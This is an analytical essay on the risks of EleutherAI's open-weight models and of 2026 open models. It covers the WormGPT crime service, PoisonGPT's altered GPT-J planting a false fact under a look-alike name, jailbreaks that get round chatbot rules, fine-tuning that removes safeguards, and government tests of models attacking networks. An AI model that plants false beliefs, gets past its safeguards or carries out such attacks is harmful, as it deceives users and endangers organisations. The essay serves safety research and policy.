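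The journalist Brian Krebs traced the seller to a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal and interviewed him for Krebs on Security (2023). The man said that about 200 customers had paid and that the service had run on GPT-J since its launch. A seller on a Russian-language forum also named GPT-J when asked about the model, according to Cybersixgill's *New WormGPT Crimeware Generates Malicious Code and Phishing Lures*. None of these accounts includes an independent examination of the model, so the link to GPT-J depends on its sellers' claims.

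Loeb & Loeb's *Cybercriminals Now Touting Criminal Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that some researchers suspected WormGPT and its rival FraudGPT were scams meant to cheat the criminals who bought them. But Sancho and Ciancaglini, in *Hype vs. Reality*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, thought WormGPT was probably the only genuine custom model on Hack Forums. They thought its imitators mostly passed requests to ChatGPT or Google's Bard with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a chatbot's rules.

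Sancho and Ciancaglini also found that criminals had little need for a model of their own, because ChatGPT already served them well for writing code and scam emails. The maker of WormGPT, which cost €100 a month, told Krebs that anyone who tested it would see no difference from a jailbroken ChatGPT or any other uncensored model. By that account, the marginal risk was close to zero.

A persuasive email is also only one part of a fraud, since it must get past spam filters and then deceive someone who can pay. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, which shares two authors with the marginal-risk paper, makes a similar point about spear phishing, or fraudulent messages tailored to one person. Showing that a model helps write such messages does not show that an open model adds to the risk.

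With GPT-J, unlike ChatGPT, no company could close the seller's account, and he could promise customers privacy. But he ended sales of WormGPT on 8 August 2023, blaming bad publicity, after he had already started blocking topics such as ransomware. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks described new versions under the same name that ran on xAI's closed Grok and on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral.

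### PoisonGPT

*PoisonGPT* demonstrated a different danger, that someone might tamper with a public model and pass it off as the original. Huynh and Hardouin used the fact-editing method ROME to alter GPT-J so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. In July 2023 they uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which omits the "h" in "EleutherAI".

Both worked for Mithril Security, which was about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from, and they invited readers to join its waiting list. Their account is still good evidence that the trick was possible, since they published the steps and Hugging Face disabled the page, but it doesn't show that the trick did any damage. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but didn't mention the planted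 falsehood. Mithril later listed the altered model under its own name, and Hugging Face's *Mithril Security* page showed 9 downloads and 2 likes for it.

The evidence that nobody would notice the edit is also weaker than it looks. Huynh and Hardouin found that the two models differed in accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on ToxiGen, but ToxiGen is a test of toxic language and would hardly detect a false belief about the moon landing. Researchers later found side effects from such edits, so a more thorough comparison might have exposed this one.

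Closed models largely avoid this danger, since a stranger can't publish an altered copy of GPT-3. Releasing weights does add a risk, but GPT-J added little to what GPT-2 and dozens of other public models already allowed. Users can also protect themselves fairly easily by downloading from the developer's real account, where only its administrators can upload.

### Disinformation

In 2021 many people feared that language models would flood public debate with convincing propaganda. VentureBeat's article on EleutherAI cited a warning from the Middlebury Institute of International Studies that such text could radicalise people into violence. That May, researchers at Georgetown University reported that opposition to sanctions on China doubled among survey respondents who had read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people. This suggested that the text could persuade its readers,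 but the experiment did not show whether propagandists could get an audience for it.

So far, language models mostly haven't made influence operations more effective. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models, and rated none of them above two on a six-point scale of influence. Meta said that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. In 2025 OpenAI's investigators said they generally hadn't seen operations win more engagement because they used AI. Anthropic found a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on social media. The personas had exchanges with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

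These operations used closed models, which supports EleutherAI's claim that a paid API doesn't keep propagandists away from the technology. The evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which can see only what people do with their own models, so one would expect it to show closed models.

In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was running its own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 instead of relying on a Western company's service. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later messages suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. None of these reports traced an operation to EleutherAI's models.

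The operators were mainly governments and companies, as Black and colleagues had predicted. EleutherAI had assumed they would train their own models, but even state-backed propagandists rented or downloaded one instead. Published weights can therefore be useful to well-funded actors too, particularly after a company has banned those actors from using its models.

Closed models also give investigators usage records that open weights don't. OpenAI and Anthropic found these operations in their own records and closed the accounts. EleutherAI had called such access controls security theatre, which was too harsh, because the controls exposed some propaganda and made it less convenient to produce, though they didn't stop it.

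Leahy's comparison with troll farms was also probably right about 2021, when GPT-J's posts needed more supervision, but it was weaker as a forecast. The operation that used Claude had a model decide when its personas should comment on or share other people's posts, a job that troll farms give to paid staff. By 2025, at least some people who sold political influence evidently thought a model was worth using for this.

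### Paid services and chatbots

Most people who built on these models were probably neither propagandists nor safety researchers. Commercial use was largely a side effect of the releases. NovelAI, a subscription service for writing fiction, fine-tuned GPT-Neo, GPT-J and later GPT-NeoX-20B for its customers. It attracted players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure built on GPT-3, who were angry that the game's maker had begun filtering their stories to meet OpenAI's rules. In 2023 the software company Databricks fine-tuned GPT-J to follow instructions in about half an hour on one machine.

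The most serious harm anyone has publicly connected with GPT-J involved a chatbot on an app called Chai. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with the chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-J that Chai had tuned. His widow believed he would still be alive without it. One of the company's founders told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai itself had made the chatbot more emotional and engaging.

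A newspaper report can't establish why someone died, and the man was already in deep distress about climate change. Still, this is the case in which it is easiest to believe that the release made a difference. OpenAI restricted open-ended companion chatbots at the time, and in 2021 it had cut off Project December, a service for talking to simulations of the dead. A start-up that wanted to sell such a product had good reason to choose public weights. But Chai might have found another model by 2023. Families have since sued over deaths that they connect with chatbots on closed models, so this kind of harm doesn't require open weights.

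Chai doesn't fit either of EleutherAI's categories well. It was a company, but not one of the rich developers that Black and colleagues had in mind, and it wasn't a malicious individual. Leahy's warning about chatbot addiction was closer to what happened than his remarks about propaganda.

### Gaps in the record

GPT-4chan, WormGPT and PoisonGPT became public because the people behind them wanted attention. Kilcher made a video, the maker of WormGPT advertised, and Mithril Security published a blog post to promote its tool. A fraudster who ran GPT-J on his own computer would have had no reason to publicize it. He would also have left no records with a company, and an email doesn't reliably show which model wrote it.

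Even a reader who knows that a text is machine-made usually can't tell which model wrote it. Werd I/O's *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial* describes a story about a media company that bought struggling newspapers and replaced their staff with AI. The story was false and machine-written, and it fooled the blogger, among others. Unless the operator of such a site makes a mistake or talks, investigators can only guess which model it used.

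The harm is hardest to judge between the releases of GPT-J in June 2021 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Spammers had fewer alternatives then, so GPT-J added the most risk, and few people were looking for machine-written spam. Public reports from those months describe little misuse apart from Kilcher's bots. GPT-J followed instructions poorly and often became incoherent in longer texts, which may have protected the public more than anything its developers or critics did.

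## Does the argument apply to the open models of 2026?

When EleutherAI argued for publishing weights, it assumed that its models were well behind the strongest private ones and could not cause a catastrophe. Both assumptions were reasonable for GPT-NeoX-20B, but the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are much closer to the frontier. Most come from Chinese companies, including Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and government testers have found that some of these models are useful for hacking.

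### The gap in months

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score for each model. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated three months and about 7 points, so the gap had changed little. Moonshot AI's open Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5.

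An average over many subjects can hide a larger or smaller gap in a dangerous one, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured hacking ability separately. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI found that leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier. It had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

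The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that range in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from long simulated attacks on computer networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI has fewer of these simulations and treats them as weaker evidence.

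AISI warns that these results do not show the gap in other capabilities, and it declines to use them as a forecast. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI did not know whether open models would make similar jumps.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, gives a slightly longer estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities, at six to seven months as of 16 October 2026, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. This does not necessarily mean the gap has widened since July, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

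Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public tests with those on tests whose questions are private. Both showed essentially the same trend, but the gap between open and closed models was little more than half as long on the public tests. If the same correction applied to Epoch's general estimate, the gap would grow from four months to nearly eight. But the private tests may understate what open models can do, because testers may run these models through hosting companies that serve degraded copies.

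In 2021, EleutherAI repeated OpenAI's estimate of a six-month lead. The estimate was too short at the time, but it is about right in 2026, even for models that anyone can download.

### What the strongest open models can do

From a lag in months, defenders can estimate roughly how long they have to prepare, but not how dangerous the open models already are. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

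Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so a well-run company would be harder to attack.

Kimi K3 was much weaker at a harder task, turning 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. It never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

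The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions still have them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Similarly, when AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more tries. An ordinary criminal would therefore find a smaller difference between open and closed models than the scores show.

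Open models can also be very cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. In late October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

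Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026).

This evidence shows that the mild record of GPT-J, whose best-known misuses were abusive posts and scam emails, is a poor guide to what people could do with models like these. It doesn't show that a published model could cause a catastrophe. Biology is also of some concern, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models tested for comparison.

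### EleutherAI's limits today

In 2021 EleutherAI said it would not publish a model with a quadrillion parameters, a limit that would allow almost any model today. Epoch describes Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as having about a trillion parameters, a thousandth of the limit. Training compute is a better measure of how much models have grown since then. Epoch estimates that training the open model Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 18 times as many as GPT-3 and about 60 times Cottier's estimate for GPT-NeoX-20B.

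EleutherAI chose that limit because no one could know what such a large model might do. Companies that publish models a few months behind the frontier mostly follow this reasoning, since testers have already studied closed models of similar ability. But it addresses only unknown dangers. Once testers have found that models of a certain ability can break into networks, an earlier model's existence is no longer reassuring.

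EleutherAI also took GPT-3's record as evidence of safety. One could make the same argument about the closed models of early 2026, but their owners monitor them. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses this control when it publishes the weights.

Black and colleagues wrote that their argument depended on the circumstances of their release. One was that stronger private models existed, and they still do. Another was that the people who stood to gain most had little money, but companies now build products on open models because the models are cheap and good enough. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Safety researchers still benefit from open models, but that is probably not the main reason companies publish them.

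EleutherAI had expected the safe period to end, and an argument that depends on such a period gives less support to each stronger release.

### How EleutherAI's safety work changed

In its early years, EleutherAI helped safety researchers mainly by giving them models to study. It did this on the principle, which it still holds, that a few companies' employees should not be the only people who decide the future of a technology it calls "highly promising and potentially dangerous". Its stated aims are to advance research on the interpretability and alignment of open models, to keep the ability to study such models from being restricted to a few companies, and to teach people about the models' abilities and risks.

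EleutherAI's safety programme now also tries to make open models safer before release, by developing safeguards that survive fine-tuning and other direct access to the weights. The group gave its reasons in *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 blog post about a study of the same name. Most developers had borrowed their safeguards from models behind APIs, and users could remove these from an open model by fine-tuning it, sometimes by accident. The post adds that effective safeguards matter more as open models approach the frontier.

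EleutherAI and FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research, also run the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator for the wider community. EleutherAI made its most substantial attempt at a safeguard during pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The group has 15 staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, so it needs partners for work on this scale.

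### Deep Ignorance: the design

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would resist retraining for harm if it had never learned the dangerous material. Stella Biderman had the idea for the study. EleutherAI worked with AISI and the University of Oxford, and CoreWeave donated some of the GPUs, as it had for GPT-NeoX-20B.

The team chose biological weapons as its example, but it worked with proxy knowledge: facts about viruses and laboratory methods that are harmless in themselves and related to dangerous ones. An existing set of multiple-choice questions, WMDP-Bio, tests this knowledge. The team removed documents about such subjects from the training text in two stages:

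1. A language model read 24,453 relevant scientific documents and produced a list of about 6,000 telltale terms. Simple software then searched the training text and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. More than 90% of documents passed and needed no further check.
2. A small classifier, which the team had trained on examples labelled by experts and by a language model, read the flagged documents. It kept the harmless ones, such as ordinary biology, and rejected the rest.

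The two stages together used less than 1% as much computing as training the models, so the computing required would not stop a large developer from doing this.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same design as the Pythia model of that size. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final stage with more scientific text and instructions. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For a "strong filter" version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main text and 9% of the final stage. For a "weak filter" version, they removed the same documents from the main text. In the final stage, they kept the flagged documents that the classifier cleared and removed the rest, about 5% of that stage. The models differed only in their training data, so any difference in knowledge came from the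 filtering.

It was difficult to test whether a model lacked knowledge, because always picking the longest answer would score 46% on WMDP-Bio, while random guessing gives 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also used a version of the test that measures how likely the model finds each option separately, so the model can't compare them.

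### Deep Ignorance: the results

On that harder version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense barely changed, although the EleutherAI post reports a slight drop in general knowledge with the strong filter.

The more important test was whether someone with the weights could teach the models the missing knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, for up to 10,000 steps. For comparison, they did the same to models protected by circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it deals with a forbidden subject.

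Circuit breaking failed quickly, and the model's score returned to that of the unfiltered one. The filtered models also learned something from the papers, but stayed noticeably behind the unfiltered model throughout. O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as more than ten times as resistant as earlier methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models gained no biological knowledge from it. This matters because companies often fine-tune open models for ordinary purposes.

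Filtering did little to stop a model from using information in its prompt. When given the abstracts of biology papers, the filtered models answered the team's 1,000 questions about them nearly as well as the unfiltered model did. A model connected to a search engine could find such papers itself, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could then search without the model. Circuit breaking did help with information in the prompt, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection. But when an attacker fine-tuned a model and also supplied the relevant text, every defence failed.

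The team also tried teaching models false biology by having Anthropic's Claude rewrite the scientific papers with errors and adding the results to the training text. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the fake papers still made them more familiar with the subject.

### Deep Ignorance: the limits

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. Their own attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and an attacker who can manage 100 steps can usually manage thousands. They think good data would be the real obstacle, since making the WMDP tests and documents cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. They don't know how much such material an attacker would need. In its post, EleutherAI claims only that the models resist tampering, not that they would withstand unlimited retraining.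 It hopes this will be enough against "data-scarce actors".

The models were also small and weak by 2025 standards. They handled only text, and the team did not train them to follow instructions. The questions measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to build a weapon. Attacks that the team didn't think of might recover more of the filtered knowledge. The study doesn't establish whether filtering works as well in a model the size of Kimi K3.

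Filtering may also work better against some dangers than others. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to obey harmful requests. Hacking looks like a difficult case because it draws on the same programming skills that make a model useful. O'Brien and colleagues did not test it, though it is the danger of open models for which government testers have the clearest evidence.

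The team published its code and models but withheld its dataset of filtered pretraining text as a precaution. EleutherAI had earlier published the whole Pile, but it now treated some text as hazardous.

### For and against publishing strong weights

Biderman made the case for openness to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum in 2023. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she argued that closed models are no safer than open ones and that secrecy only hides their dangers. Users can easily get round the filters on commercial models, she wrote, and companies regularly suspend researchers who test their limits. With open training data, anyone can check whether a model copied its output or worked it out. She also argued that developers can't foresee every use of a model, so the people who deploy it need to know its weaknesses.

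She asked the government for more computing power for public research. She also asked for clear copyright rules, because legal uncertainty was discouraging organisations from publishing their training data. No American university had trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had.

Biderman's criticism of filters has held up, as AISI's and CAISI's tests show that weak safeguards are a problem for open models too. But a company can repair the filters on a closed model, and nobody can do that for a downloaded copy. Biderman also doesn't specify in her statement a level of ability at which a developer should keep the weights private. EleutherAI's later work on filtering partly addresses this by trying to make a model safe to publish in at least one respect.

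Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made the best-known case for restriction in 2023, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that publishing had been good for most software and most AI models so far. They argued that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers could get many of the benefits in other ways, such as gradual release and special access for researchers. In 2021 EleutherAI had also set a limit beyond which a developer should not publish, but it based that limit on model size, while Seger and colleagues based theirs on dangerous abilities.

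Some people from both camps now work together. Stephen Casper and Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering study, wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) with Seger and others. According to *The Open-Weight Problem*, a newsletter article, the paper lists 16 unsolved problems, from training data to monitoring what people do with a model after release. The work is useful whether or not governments restrict weights, since developers are already publishing strong models.

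Connor Leahy went much further than EleutherAI, his old group. In March 2023 he signed the open letter that asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *The Compendium* (2024), he and four co-authors argued that the race to build AI more capable than people could end in human extinction. Neither text is mainly about open weights, but someone who wants companies to stop building stronger models has little reason to want those models published.

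Among American think tanks, the libertarian Cato Institute takes the opposite view. In *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* (2026), it accepts that concerns about cybersecurity and about Chinese models in some infrastructure are real, but sees a greater danger in the government favouring one type of AI over another, which would limit innovation and liberty. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), the conservative Manhattan Institute proposes protecting the leading companies from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks. That could give researchers a dependable supply of strong models, provided the tests could stop a release.

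### Government policy

The US government has so far declined to restrict open weights. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting them for the time being. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

By 2026 the US government had begun to review the most capable models before release, but it left out open ones. An order that President Trump signed in June lets the government get access to certain models in the 30 days before they come out. In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework for this voluntary review would exempt open models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that the framework covers only closed American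 models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open models might face review later if their abilities rose sharply.

The exemption is odd as a safety measure, because a test before release is most valuable for a model whose weights nobody can recall. A company can correct or withdraw a closed model later. One practical defence is that American open models have been well behind closed ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, compared with 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro. This defence weakens if American companies publish stronger open models, as the Manhattan Institute wants.

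The strongest open models are Chinese, and the US government has less influence over those. Reuters reported that officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had stopped short of restricting it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can work only at the right points.

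### Which claims carry over to strong models

EleutherAI's claim that some safety research requires weights applies at least as well to the models of 2026. AISI, which is worried about open weights, also says that some safety research requires them, including work by one of its own teams. Closed models can hinder research even when researchers only use them as tools. O'Brien, who is now building a new safety laboratory, wrote in 2026 that he had begun to run into restrictions on AI research in Anthropic's Claude Fable while working on the safety of pretraining.

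The claim that small models lack important properties also applies to the open models of 2026, if "small" refers to ability instead of parameter count. An open model four to seven months behind the frontier is far better for studying deception or evaluation awareness than GPT-NeoX-20B was.

EleutherAI's claim that the models can't cause a catastrophe was about models of GPT-3's scale, so it does not apply to the open models of 2026. Developers now have to show separately that each stronger model can't cause one. Filtering the training data might help them show this for biology, though the evidence comes from models much weaker than the ones that need the protection.

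The claim that nobody can stop the spread is now partly true for open weights too. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 appeared in the summer of 2026, so if either company had kept its weights private, the public would still have had a similar model. This makes each company's decision less important and gives each an excuse to publish. But the supply depends on a few companies, and Z.ai's delay shows that they can choose to wait. If they all stopped publishing, volunteers could not replace them.

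EleutherAI's claim that a few rich actors do most of the harm is much less convincing for strong models, because a small criminal group can afford a $1,000 attack on a browser. EleutherAI now takes this worry into account in its own research, where it designed the filtering mainly to hinder attackers with little data and money.

The claim that a release mainly helps outsiders is still partly right, because the leading companies have better models and gain little from the weights. But outsiders now include large businesses and hackers as well as underfunded researchers. A strong open model gives the researchers something they can't get elsewhere, but hackers can also use it as a capable assistant that no company can switch off.
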